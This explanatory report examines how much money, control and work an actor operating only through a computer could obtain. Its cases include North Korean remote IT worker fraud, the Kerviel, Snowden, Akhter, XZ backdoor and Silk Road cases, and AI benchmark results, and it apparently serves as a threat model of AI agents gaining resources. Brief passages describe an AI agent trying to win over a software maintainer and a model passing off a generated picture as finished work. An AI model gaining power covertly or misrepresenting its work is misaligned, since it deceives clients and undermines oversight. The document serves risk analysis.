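The averages also depend on what prosecutors count. Prince's figure looks low partly because prosecutors traced money from only some of the companies. When they first charged him in January 2025, SecurityWeek reported the total as $866,000, and the indictment attributed that sum to 10 of the 64 companies, or about $87,000 each. The type of work also matters. Didenko's customers mostly took short contracts on freelance websites, and 40 companies paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in total, or less than $25,000 per company.

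The helpers received little of the money. Knoot received about 6 percent of the revenue from his laptop farm, and Wang's group about 14 percent. In Georgia, three men lent their identities and hosted laptops for workers who earned $1.28 million, according to the Justice Department. One of them, an active-duty soldier, received at least $51,397. Another received $3,450, and the third, who also took a drug test in a worker's place, received $4,500.

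The companies received work for the salaries they paid, whereas victims of cryptocurrency theft get nothing in return. The companies' clearest loss is the cost of checking and cleaning their systems afterward. The four companies in Knoot's case spent more than $500,000 on this, twice what they had paid in wages. Wang's victims lost at least $3 million in legal fees, repairs and other damages.

### How much North Korea earns

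In *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* (2026), the US Treasury put North Korea's revenue from these workers at "nearly $800 million in 2024" but didn't explain how it got that number. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, which includes the United States, had estimated $350 million to $800 million for the same year. The Treasury was probably quoting the top of that range, so its figure shouldn't count as an independent estimate.

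A UN panel that monitored the sanctions until 2024 gave a lower estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year. Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year* reports that the panel assumed about 3,000 workers abroad and 1,000 in North Korea. The panel had earlier put the number abroad at 3,000 to 10,000. In early 2025, the 11 governments gave what they called a conservative estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 workers abroad and 450 to 1,200 in North Korea.

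These numbers fit together badly. The governments put average earnings at about $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year. At that rate, the UN panel's 4,000 workers would bring in $480 million, which is well within its range. But the governments' highest count, 3,200 workers, would bring in only $384 million, near the bottom of theirs. For those 3,200 workers to bring in $800 million, each would have to earn $250,000 a year.

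A few workers earn far more than the average, and one manager in Russia set targets of up to $100,000 a month. But 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), a review by a website that specializes in North Korea, gives the typical range as $3,500 to $10,000 a month, which widens the gap. Either the governments have missed many workers or the $800 million figure is too high.

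Court records can't settle which estimate is right. The five cases in the table total about $26 million over seven years, while even the lowest estimate is $250 million for one year. The workers also have customers in Europe and Asia, and prosecutors find only some of the American customers. Most of the estimated total therefore rests on intelligence that outsiders can't check.

Even $800 million is only about an eighth of the $6.3 billion that hackers stole from Binance in October 2026. The salaries are steadier, though. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) estimates that the North Korean government receives 85 to 90 percent of what the workers bring in.

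### What else the workers did

According to the FBI, the workers almost always take company data, if only because their bosses make most of them record their screens to prove they are working. From January to April 2024, someone in the Wang scheme copied files from a California defense contractor that makes AI-powered equipment, including technical data that US law bars from export.

Dismissed workers used to recommend another of their own identities for the vacancy. Since about October 2024, more of them have threatened to publish the company's code or give it to a competitor unless the company pays. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, described both practices to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team.

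There is less evidence that workers pass their access on to North Korea's hacking units. The Treasury Department reports that some workers have planted malware in company networks, and the 11 governments report that workers and hackers increasingly cooperate. 38 North objects that the governments don't explain how this cooperation is organized or whether it is routine.

Some workers who steal for themselves don't seem to be trained thieves. A developer at Munchables, a blockchain game, took $62.5 million in March 2024 but cashed out only $6,220 before the money went back. Others did better with smaller thefts. Workers at an Atlanta blockchain company stole over $900,000, according to HSToday's *DOJ Cracks Down on North Korean Cybercrime Scheme Targeting U.S. Companies*.

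Government jobs have been harder to get. Chapman's workers tried to get jobs at two US agencies and generally failed. But by August 2026, the FBI was investigating a North Korean who had allegedly found work supporting a federal agency, according to Holland & Knight's *FBI Investigating North Korean Remote IT Staffer Working for U.S. Agency* (2026).

### How employers caught them, and how long it took

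*North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a man who applied in June 2025 for a remote job at Nisos, a company that investigates this kind of fraud. He called himself an AI specialist in Florida. His résumé repeated the job advertisement almost word for word and listed software he claimed to have used before it existed. In the interviews his eyes moved as if he were reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying his answers. When the interviewers then asked how he had coped with a recent hurricane, which they had made up, he said his area had had only a little wind and rain.

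Nisos sent him a laptop anyway and watched through its camera. The laptop was in a closet full of other companies' computers. About 40 devices were on the network, roughly 20 of them were in use, and several false employees were working for different companies.

Few employers are this suspicious or have staff who study North Korean fraud. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The company caught him only because he started loading malicious software as soon as his laptop arrived. He would probably have lasted longer if he had just done the job he was hired for.

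Chapman's laptop farm ran for three years and Prince's for four. Knoot's ran for about 13 months and ended because the FBI searched his home, not because any of his four employers had complained publicly. Companies rarely complain in public. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, an analysis by two South Korean researchers, attributes their silence to fear of lawsuits and lost customers.

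The evidence from court cases is biased in both directions. The workers who are best at their jobs may never appear in it, which would make these workers look less capable than they are. Failed applications don't appear either, which makes the jobs look easier to get, and nobody has published how many applications a worker sends for each job he gets.

Employers now have long lists of warning signs, such as internet phone numbers, reused résumés and a delivery address that doesn't match the applicant's documents. *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden, adds reluctance to join an unplanned video call. Honest applicants show many of these signs too. The FBI warns that no single sign is reliable and that strict filters will reject qualified applicants. Lists of known false names are especially unfair, because the names often belong to Americans whose identities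 the fraudulent workers stole.

The security company CrowdStrike told Otto that since May 2026 the workers have adapted by making the hardware that feeds video into a call look like an ordinary webcam.

### AI tools, and the return of human stand-ins

In the scheme's early years, a worker who faced a video interview would put an accomplice on camera, complain of technical problems and move the conversation to a phone call or text chat. AI tools later made the accomplice less necessary. According to CSIS, workers have used them to write résumés and cover letters in bulk, create profile pictures and alter their faces and voices during interviews. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued jointly in July, says that clumsy translation used to give workers away but that a language model can now write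 a convincing profile.

Even so, the FBI reported in October 2026 that workers were paying Americans for more kinds of help than before. The helpers sit in on interviews and meetings, appear on camera, give fingerprints, provide urine samples for drug tests and lend social media accounts with years of genuine history. The July alert also describes stand-ins who meet clients in person to win their trust.

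The FBI attributes this to employers and police getting better at catching the workers. Employers had responded to fake documents and AI-generated faces, which may get through a video call, by asking for things software can't produce, such as a urine sample or a signature for a parcel. After its own scare, KnowBe4 began checking fingerprints, and it now sends laptops only to shipping company counters where the new employee has to show photo identification.

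A worker can get past such checks by paying someone to attend, but this makes each job more expensive and adds another person who might reveal the arrangement. A company can also compare the person who gave the fingerprints with the one who later appears in meetings, so the worker has to keep paying the same stand-in or risk a mismatch.

Some workers now get hired by a Western company, then pay a freelancer, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do the work. They pay other freelancers to fill in applications all day or take the interviews. AI models can do much of the programming, but these workers still pay people because someone has to attend the meetings.

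### Strength or dependence?

The laptop hosts were the kind of long-term, secretive accomplices that Timothy B. Lee doubted an AI could find, and many had probably never met the people they were helping. Chapman hosted laptops for three years. The work was much easier to live with than arson, since it mostly meant keeping computers switched on. According to the FBI, the remote workers looked for Americans in financial trouble who would follow instructions without asking questions.

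Many of the hosts also knew only part of the truth. The men in Georgia knew the workers were abroad, but workers often claim to be Chinese, or Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. In Ukraine, trainers on social media promote hosting laptops for "Chinese" clients as passive income and assure people it is legal. These hosts resemble the unknowing helpers in the crimes Joshua Krook imagines, though the real crime is much simpler.

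When helpers or employers stop cooperating, some workers try to coerce them. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) quotes the FBI as saying that workers have hired Americans to show up at companies and at laptop hosts' homes to intimidate them. So far this seems to have involved threats but not violence.

The wider use of facilitators is evidence that the workers depend on them, because without facilitators the workers could keep more of the money. Every job with a company laptop requires somebody at an American address, whom the FBI can find and arrest. When Polish police arrested Didenko in 2024, he had been supporting at least 300 North Korean workers. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports widespread disruption, but the only specific loss it mentions is jobs at two or more US companies. Workers inside North Korea are more exposed to such arrests than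 those in China because they rely on foreign helpers for more steps.

But the workers depend much less on any particular helper, and they have deliberately reduced that risk by spreading their computers across many homes, so that one arrest ends only a few jobs. In September 2026 the authorities searched more than 40 homes in Texas and took 187 laptops and other devices, which is fewer than five per home. Chapman had more than 90 in hers. CrowdStrike helped with the operation and had every reason to praise it, but expected it to have only a limited and mostly local effect.

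It is less clear whether anyone other than a state could do this on the same scale. According to the FBI, North Korea is the only country that devotes a national organization to employment fraud, with managers, quotas and its own people to bring the money home. Someone who wanted only a few jobs would need much less, and private sellers already offered most of it. Didenko managed as many as 871 identities and paid Americans in three states to host computers. His website sold these services to overseas workers, not just North Koreans, until the Justice Department seized it in May 2024.

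## How much control over an organisation can come through an account?

A North Korean who gets a remote job under a false name also gets an account on the employer's systems. Some employees hired under their real names have used such accounts to do far more than their employers intended.

An account can give someone three kinds of power over an organisation. They can damage it by losing its money, revealing its secrets or destroying its records. They can steer it by getting it to make particular decisions while it otherwise works normally. Or they can found an organisation and run it. Damage is usually the easiest, because it may take only one command and nobody else has to agree.

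### How permissions magnify keystrokes

Each account has permissions, which are the actions the computer system will accept from it, such as reading a folder, approving a payment or deleting a database. The system checks whether the account has permission for each command, but it usually can't check whether the command is sensible. Deleting a million records can take one line of typing, just as deleting one can, while burning a million paper records would take a truck and probably several days.

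Other accounts are powerful because people believe what comes from them. In 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, and posted a false report that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. *Syrian Electronic Army hacker gets prison time for attacks on Western targets* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the US stock market briefly lost $136 billion in value. Nobody took that money, and prices recovered within minutes. The hackers had no permissions on any stock exchange, but their post moved the market because traders trusted the account and trading programs acted on what it posted.

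Organisations limit what an account can do with technical controls, which block a command, or with rules, which forbid employees to give the command and rely on someone noticing if they do. Rules are cheaper and more flexible, but they fail if an employee can also change the records that supervisors check.

### Jérôme Kerviel's hidden bets

Jérôme Kerviel was a junior trader at Société Générale, a large French bank. The bank limited his team of eight to €125 million at risk at the end of each day. In the first weeks of January 2008, he alone bet about €50 billion on stock market indexes. That was 400 times the team's limit and more than the bank's total capital, according to the bank's own account, *Kerviel case* (2016).

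The risk department checked the €125 million limit every day against the trades on record, so Kerviel altered the record. After placing a real bet, he entered an imaginary trade that seemed to cancel it out. He chose types of trade that nobody would try to confirm until much later, and deleted each one before then and entered another. Societe Generale's internal investigation report, *Mission Green* (2008), counted 947 of these trades. It also found 115 pairs of imaginary trades that hid his profits. In one pair, he recorded buying 2.27 million shares in a solar company at €63 and selling them at €53, which hid €22.7 million of profit.

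By the end of 2007, Kerviel had a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Then share prices fell. The bank discovered his new bets on the weekend of January 19 and closed them over the next few days at a loss of €6.4 billion, which the earlier profit reduced to €4.9 billion. The investigators found no sign that Kerviel had embezzled any money. He stood to gain a bonus, and had asked for €600,000.

Kerviel made all the trades through a computer, and the investigators found no sign that he had used anyone else's login without their knowledge. But his experience at the bank also helped him a great deal. He had been an assistant trader for more than two years, so he knew how the controls worked and was friendly with many of the people who ran them. When they questioned a trade, he gave them a false explanation, and on seven occasions he backed it up with a forged email. His assistant entered almost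 15 percent of the fictitious trades, although the courts held only Kerviel criminally responsible. The case therefore combines computer access with inside experience, and a stranger with the same login might have run out of believable answers much sooner.

Poor supervision also helped Kerviel. His direct supervisor resigned in January 2007, and the bank took two and a half months to replace him. By the end of March, he had a hidden position of €5.5 billion. A French appeal court said in 2016 that the loss "could not have been incurred without the woefully inadequate oversight systems" at the bank, according to Gulf Times' *French court cuts rogue trader Kerviel's 4.9bn damages to 1mn*. Kerviel says his superiors knew what he was doing, which the bank denies.

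Kerviel's conviction for forgery, breach of trust and entering false data became final in 2014. He was due to serve three years in prison but left with an electronic tag after less than five months, as Smith (2014) reported in *French rogue trader Kerviel to go free next week*. The 2016 ruling set the damages he owed at €1 million, which Societe Generale called realistic given what he could pay. He lost a bid for a retrial in 2018, according to Arab News' *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel loses bid for retrial* (2018).

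### Edward Snowden's documents

Edward Snowden worked in Hawaii as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government. His work included administering computer systems, which often requires wide access, so he could open files unrelated to his own tasks. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of secret documents about the agency's surveillance programs. A congressional committee later said he had taken about 1.5 million documents. Snowden disputes such counts, and journalists have published only a small fraction of that number.

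He had to be there in person. The NSA keeps its secret files on a network with no connection to the public internet, so he had to work at a terminal inside a guarded site. To get that job, he had passed a government background investigation under his own name. He says he carried the files out on tiny memory cards. He then flew to Hong Kong and met the journalists in a hotel room. This is another mixed case, and it is little evidence of what someone outside the building could have done.

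The disclosures also changed policy. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which the public had known little about before Snowden. He could choose what to reveal and to whom, but he had no control over what editors, judges and legislators did about it.

US prosecutors charged Edward Snowden in June 2013 with theft of government property and two offenses under the Espionage Act. He has not stood trial, because he reached Russia that month and stayed there. Russia made him a citizen in 2022.

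### The Akhter brothers' last hour

A case from 2025 is better evidence of what someone can do through an account without anyone on site. Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, which provides software to more than 45 US government agencies and stores data for some of them. On February 18, Opexus fired both brothers in an online meeting after learning that Sohaib had a criminal record.

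According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), Opexus disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., and he failed to get in when he tried five minutes later. Muneeb's account still worked. At 4:56 he locked other users out of a government database and gave the command to delete it. Two minutes later he deleted one belonging to the Department of Homeland Security, and by 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases. He didn't know how to hide what he had done, so he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

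The two brothers had the same employer, the same grievance and similar skills, but Opexus had switched off only one of their accounts. That left one brother unable to do anything, while the other could delete a database about every 35 seconds.

Unlike the deletions, other parts of the crime required someone to be physically present. Muneeb copied about 1,800 files from his work laptop to a USB drive, and a few days later an accomplice wiped both brothers' laptops. A decade earlier, Sohaib, then a contractor at the State Department, had tried to install a device inside one of its buildings to collect data remotely, but failed, according to SC Magazine's *Akhter twins sentenced to prison for hacking State Dept*.

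Both brothers went to prison for crimes in that earlier case, yet Opexus hired them. The company told CyberScoop that its background checks went back seven years (*Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins accused of insider breach*). The brothers had pleaded guilty in 2015, more than eight years before the first of them joined. They were hired under their real names, but an actor who exists only online would first have to steal an account like Muneeb's or get hired under a false identity.

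The damage was probably less lasting than one would expect from the number of databases. Several agencies temporarily lost the systems they use to handle public requests for government records, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards*. Opexus says it helped its customers restore data, but it did not tell CyberScoop how much they recovered.

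Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in a password and illegally possessing guns. Sohaib faces up to 21 years in prison, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026) gave September 9 as his sentencing date. The department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, lists a sentencing hearing for December 16, 2026, but does not specify which brother it is for.

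### How "Jia Tan" took over XZ

Steering an organisation takes longer, because the people in it have to keep cooperating. XZ Utils is a free file-compression program that comes with most versions of the Linux operating system. It is open source, so anyone can read its code and suggest changes, but only a maintainer can accept them and publish new versions. For years the only maintainer was Lasse Collin, who worked unpaid.

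On October 29, 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless change, and later sent useful ones. In April 2022 an account named Jigar Kumar began complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, and another named Dennis Ens soon joined in. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand the project to someone else.

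By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code without asking anyone, and in March 2023 published a new version for the first time. Nobody knows who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the events from public emails and code records, concludes that Kumar and Ens were probably fake accounts created to pressure Collin, and that the pressure worked.

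The pressure may not have been decisive. Collin wrote on May 19, 2022, after a first complaint from Kumar but before most of the pressure, that Jia Tan had been helping him privately and might get a bigger role. Collin was an overworked volunteer, and a competent person's offer to do the work for free might have been enough on its own. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined the project's records and found that Jia Tan mostly contributed code in 2022, then did most of the maintenance in 2023, including work on translations and the system that builds the program. For much of the time, then, the attacker was doing a real job, apparently well.

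In February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that seemed to be samples for testing the compression, which reviewers had no reason to read closely. The instructions that activated it were only in the packages he prepared for Linux distributors, not in the public code. Once installed on certain systems, the code created a backdoor in SSH, the program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands without logging in.

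The organizations that assemble Linux systems decide which programs to include, so Jia Tan had to persuade them to adopt the new version. He emailed a Fedora developer and asked Ubuntu to update. An account named Hans Jansen made the same request to Debian. Several test versions of Linux included the backdoor within weeks.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, then noticed that SSH logins on his machine were using more processing power than they should. He traced the problem to XZ and warned the public on March 29, 2024, although he was not a security researcher and had not been looking for an attack. The compromised version never spread widely and did no damage, according to O'Reilly's *Attacking Supply Chains at the Source*.

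Freund's discovery was lucky, but the plan was already in trouble. The backdoor had caused errors in a common testing tool, and Jia Tan had rushed out a second version to hide them. Developers of another program had also just made a change that would have removed the link between XZ and SSH. Linux systems that adopted that change would have been safe even if Freund had noticed nothing. Those that released a new version before adopting it might have given the attacker access to a great many servers.

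As far as anyone knows, nobody ever met Jia Tan, so this case is unaided. It is also the best evidence that a computer-only actor can gain real authority over something other people depend on, although the organization he took over consisted of one tired man and about ten active participants in its chat channel. A company with a personnel department would presumably have asked more questions. Przymus and Durieux warn that automation could make such attacks easier, since much of the work is patient, ordinary programming. An AI agent has since tried to win over a software maintainer.

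### Satoshi Nakamoto's authority over Bitcoin

Whoever invented Bitcoin, the first successful cryptocurrency, used the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Nakamoto posted a paper describing the design to a cryptography mailing list in October 2008, released the software in January 2009, and worked on it with volunteers through email and an internet forum. In 2011 Nakamoto told a collaborator that they had moved on to other things, and disappeared. Nobody has proved who Nakamoto was, and no collaborator is known to have met them.

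Nakamoto had real authority in those two years. In August 2010 someone exploited an error in the software to create 184 billion bitcoins, although the system was designed never to have more than 21 million. Nakamoto published a corrected version within hours. As people installed it, their computers rejected the record containing the false coins, which solved the problem.

But Nakamoto's authority depended on people choosing to follow. Anyone could refuse to install the correction or write a rival version. In December 2010 some users wanted WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, to take donations in bitcoin. Nakamoto thought the attention would destroy such a small project, but could only plead with WikiLeaks not to do it. WikiLeaks later said it had agreed and decided to wait, and it began accepting bitcoin in June 2011.

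Timothy B. Lee doubted that a faceless AI could inspire long commitment from people secretly helping it do harm. Volunteers did give years of work to the project of an equally faceless founder, but that work was legal and public, and many of them held coins that would become more valuable if the project succeeded.

Nakamoto also became extremely rich, at least on paper. Researchers have estimated from early records that Nakamoto created about 1.1 million bitcoins for themselves, worth around $70 billion at November 2026 prices. Almost none of those coins have ever moved, so nobody knows how much someone without a public identity could buy with such a fortune. Trying to sell much of it would attract enormous attention and probably push the price down.

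Nakamoto is an exceptional case. Many people have since launched cryptocurrencies anonymously, and most of their projects are worthless. Bitcoin also needed very little managing, since the software did the bookkeeping and there was no payroll, office or customer service.

### Silk Road and the murders that never happened

Ross Ulbricht, a young American with a degree in physics, ran something much more like a company. In early 2011 he opened Silk Road, a website where people bought and sold illegal drugs, and used software to hide its location. Buyers paid in bitcoin. The site held the money until the goods arrived, then took a commission. According to evidence at his trial, Silk Road handled about $214 million in sales in under three years and earned about $13 million in commissions.

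Ulbricht, who called himself Dread Pirate Roberts, set the fees, banned sellers, settled disputes and paid a small staff whom he knew only online, all from his laptop. Thousands of sellers obeyed his rules because he controlled the site where their customers were and held their money until each sale was complete. He never touched most of the drugs, which sellers sent through the post. At the beginning, though, he also had to act offline. The site had nothing to sell, so he grew several pounds of hallucinogenic mushrooms himself, and a friend he knew in person helped him with the programming.

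Ulbricht's power over Silk Road didn't extend to violence. In January 2013 a federal agent stole about $350,000 in bitcoin from the site, using the login of Curtis Green, an employee whom police had just arrested in Utah. The theft appeared to be Green's doing, and Ulbricht asked a drug smuggler he knew online to have Green killed and paid him $80,000. The smuggler was a different federal agent working undercover, who sent back staged photographs of Green's death.

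A few months later, someone threatened to publish the names of Silk Road's users. Ulbricht paid about $650,000 to a person who claimed to belong to a motorcycle gang, first to kill the blackmailer and then to kill four other people. Canadian police found no killings that matched, and the supposed gang member was almost certainly a swindler, who may also have been the blackmailer. In all, Ulbricht paid about $730,000 for six murders, none of which took place.

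Ulbricht had money, an organisation and a strong reputation among criminals, but he was still easy to cheat because he couldn't check in person. The people who hired arsonists in London had the same problem, so they asked for video. A burning building is easy to recognise and usually appears in the local news, whereas a photograph of one dead man is fairly easy to fake. Ulbricht also couldn't complain to anyone about being cheated, and he had no one to hold his payment until the job was done, as he did for buyers on Silk Road.

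Ulbricht couldn't reliably tell who worked for him either. By mid-2013 an undercover agent had taken over a staff member's account and was drawing a salary from the site. Investigators identified Ulbricht partly because he had once used an email address containing his name in a forum post connected with the project. On October 1, 2013, agents arrested him in a San Francisco library and seized his laptop while he was logged in as the site's administrator, which gave them his permissions as well as his records.

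A New York jury convicted Ulbricht in 2015 of drug trafficking, computer hacking, money laundering and other crimes. The jury did not have to rule on the murder plots, but the judge took them into account when sentencing him to life in prison without parole. Prosecutors in Maryland dropped a separate charge over Green in 2018, and President Trump pardoned Ulbricht in January 2025.

| Case | What the actor controlled | Part done in person | Kind of case |
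|---|---|---|---|
| Kerviel, 2005–2008 | Hidden bets of up to about €50 billion | Years in the office with the staff who checked his trades | Mixed |
| Nakamoto, 2008–2011 | Bitcoin's early software | None known | Unaided |
| Silk Road, 2011–2013 | A market with about $214 million in sales | Ulbricht grew the first stock; sellers posted the rest | Mixed at first, then helped |
| Snowden, 2013 | A large collection of secret files | Worked in a guarded site and carried the files out | Mixed |
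| "Jia Tan," 2021–2024 | New versions of XZ | None known | Unaided |
| Akhter brothers, 2025 | About 96 government databases | None for the deletions | Unaided |

### What insiders usually cost

Most insiders do far less damage than Kerviel. The *2025 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report*, by the American research company Ponemon Institute, covers 7,868 insider incidents at 349 organizations. About a quarter involved an employee or contractor who meant harm. More than half came from carelessness, and in the rest an outsider had tricked someone or stolen their credentials. The malicious incidents cost an average of about $715,000 each. Kerviel's €4.9 billion loss was worth about $7 billion at the time, roughly 10,000 times as much.

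The average has limitations. The institute included only organizations with at least one significant incident, so the study can't show how often insiders cause trouble in general. Its figures come from interviews with staff at those organizations, and few companies know exactly what an incident cost them. The totals also include spending on monitoring and investigation, as well as the damage itself. The report's sponsor, DTEX, sells software for monitoring employees and benefits if the figures look alarming.

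Other gaps could instead make the figure too low. The study omits insiders who were never caught, and a few enormous losses could raise the true average well above what a sample of 349 organizations is likely to find. The study also doesn't separate people who worked on site from those who only logged in remotely, so it can't show how much of the damage depended on being in the building.

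## How much can be earned and bought lawfully through a computer?

Apart from Satoshi Nakamoto's bitcoins, nearly all the money in the cases so far came from theft, fraud or work under a false name. Far more money changes hands lawfully. US employers pay well over $10 trillion a year in wages, and by one widely cited estimate 46 percent of wages go to jobs that people could do from home. An agent that could earn even a small part of the wages from those jobs would have little need to steal, since they total more than 700 times the $6.3 billion that thieves took from Binance in October 2026.

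### Jobs that people can do from home

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated how much of the economy could continue during pandemic restrictions. It used government surveys of nearly 1,000 occupations and excluded any occupation with at least one of 15 features that rule out working from home, such as spending most of the day on foot or having to repair machines. The remaining occupations made up 37 percent of US jobs and, because they tend to pay better, 46 percent of wages.

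The method wrongly classes couriers and childcare workers as able to work entirely from home, and wrongly excludes travel agents and tax examiners. When Dingel and Neiman rated the occupations by hand, the total was slightly lower. They call 37 percent an upper bound, because they excluded only jobs that were clearly impossible at home. In 2018, fewer than a quarter of full-time workers did any work at home on an average day. The share of jobs that can be done at home is lower in poorer countries, and is below 25 percent in Mexico and Turkey.

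Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later used the language model GPT-4o to label each task in the same database. He found that people could do 34 percent of tasks remotely, but all five of the most important tasks could be done remotely in only 13 percent of occupations. He thinks the gap exists partly because people accepted lower standards in the pandemic, when doctors saw patients by video.

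The 13 percent figure is probably the better guide for an agent with only a computer, though it is still too high. A person working from home still has a body and a legal identity. Dingel and Neiman count 98 percent of American teachers as able to work from home, as most did in 2020, but young children still needed an adult in the room with them. A salesperson may work from home all year except for two flights to see the largest customer. A lawyer needs a license, and an American employer has to inspect a new employee's identity documents. North Korean programmers could do the work from China but needed someone at a US address to look after the laptop.

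An AI agent can't be an employee or hold a license in its own name, so it can earn money lawfully only through a person or company that sells its work. The wage figures therefore show the size of the market, but not how much of it an agent could collect.

### If AI did all the remote work

Barnett also estimated what would happen to the economy if AI could do every remote task. He used a standard formula:

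$$Y = A\left[\alpha R^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

*Y* is total output, *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* is the amount of in-person work and *A* is general productivity. The weight on remote work, *α*, is 34 percent. The result depends mostly on *ρ*, which sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). If *σ* is low, the scarcer kind of work limits total output, as when a builder has a thousand architects and one bricklayer.

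Barnett increased remote work by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and assumed that half of the people AI displaced would take in-person jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, output roughly doubles. At that elasticity, even unlimited remote work can raise output to only 1/0.66, or about 1.5, times its old level, and the extra in-person workers raise that by a quarter, to about 1.9 times. With an elasticity of 10, output grows more than tenfold, which Barnett considers more likely.

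His main evidence for a high elasticity is that US output fell by only about 9 percent in early 2020, when roughly a third of workers went home. This is weak evidence because most of those people kept doing the same jobs while others kept the warehouses and hospitals running, so the balance between desk work and in-person work hardly changed. We can infer little from it about how a hundred times as much desk work would affect an economy.

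Barnett's estimates assume complete automation and give no date for it. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the period to 2030. In the most modest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by then.

A richer economy also wouldn't necessarily make any one agent rich. If thousands of copies of a model offer to do the same bookkeeping, the price will fall toward the cost of running them, and most of the benefit will go to customers.

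### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best measure of how much paid remote work AI can do now. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, along with the brief and files used for each. The projects include product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

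An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional and produces its own version. Three people compare the two versions and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's as at least as good. A project passes if at least two of them say yes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects. It would have earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. The evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent. One video lasted 8 seconds when the client had wanted 8 minutes.

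By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November its successor had reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 percent. Better tools explain some of the rise since 2025. By mid-2026, the testers were giving each agent more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized its work until it improved.

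Passing the test also doesn't guarantee a profit. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on computing per project. If it had always spent that much, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average price of $633. The actual cost was lower because it often spent less. At a 41.3 percent pass rate, the same limit would mean a cost of at most about $360 per accepted project, which would leave a profit on the average job. But clients would still reject more than half of the work, and a freelancer with that record would soon stop getting hired.

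The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do. Its projects involve no physical work, teamwork or conversation with the client. The agent doesn't have to find the client, agree on a price, collect the money or pass a freelance site's identity check.

Some bad work may also get past a client at first. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude, untextured 3D model of a bathroom along with a handsome picture of it that it had made with an image generator. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which accepted more than twice as much of the newer models' work as human judges did. This suggests that a business in which AI agents check one another's work may miss flaws that people would catch.

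Kelly Hong of Epoch AI (2026) ran a less formal test for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, using tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Operating a desktop

Agents can do many freelance projects largely by writing code. OSWorld, a set of tests released in 2024, measures whether they can also operate ordinary desktop programs. According to LLM Stats, a site that collects test results, people completed about 72 percent of the tasks at launch and the best model completed about 12 percent. By mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5 percent on a corrected version, but the typical task took a person only about two minutes.

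XLANG Lab, which created the test, then released a much harder one, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim on an old-fashioned website. It reads amounts off messy receipts, checks them against email and bank records, and looks up an employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the agent should do. The agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user.

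Opus 4.8 did best of the first models tested, completing 20.6 percent of the tasks. It rarely had trouble clicking and typing, but like the other agents, it forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived while it was working, guessed when it should have asked, and didn't check its results.

Companies have since published much higher scores, but these are for partial credit. Each task has about 27 checkpoints, and Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the agent passes all of them. A partial score is the average share passed. Anthropic reports a partial score of 89.3 percent for Fable 5.2 on a subset of OSWorld 2.1, a revised version. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, apparently also for partial credit, at about 40 minutes per task. These two scores aren't directly comparable because the versions differ.

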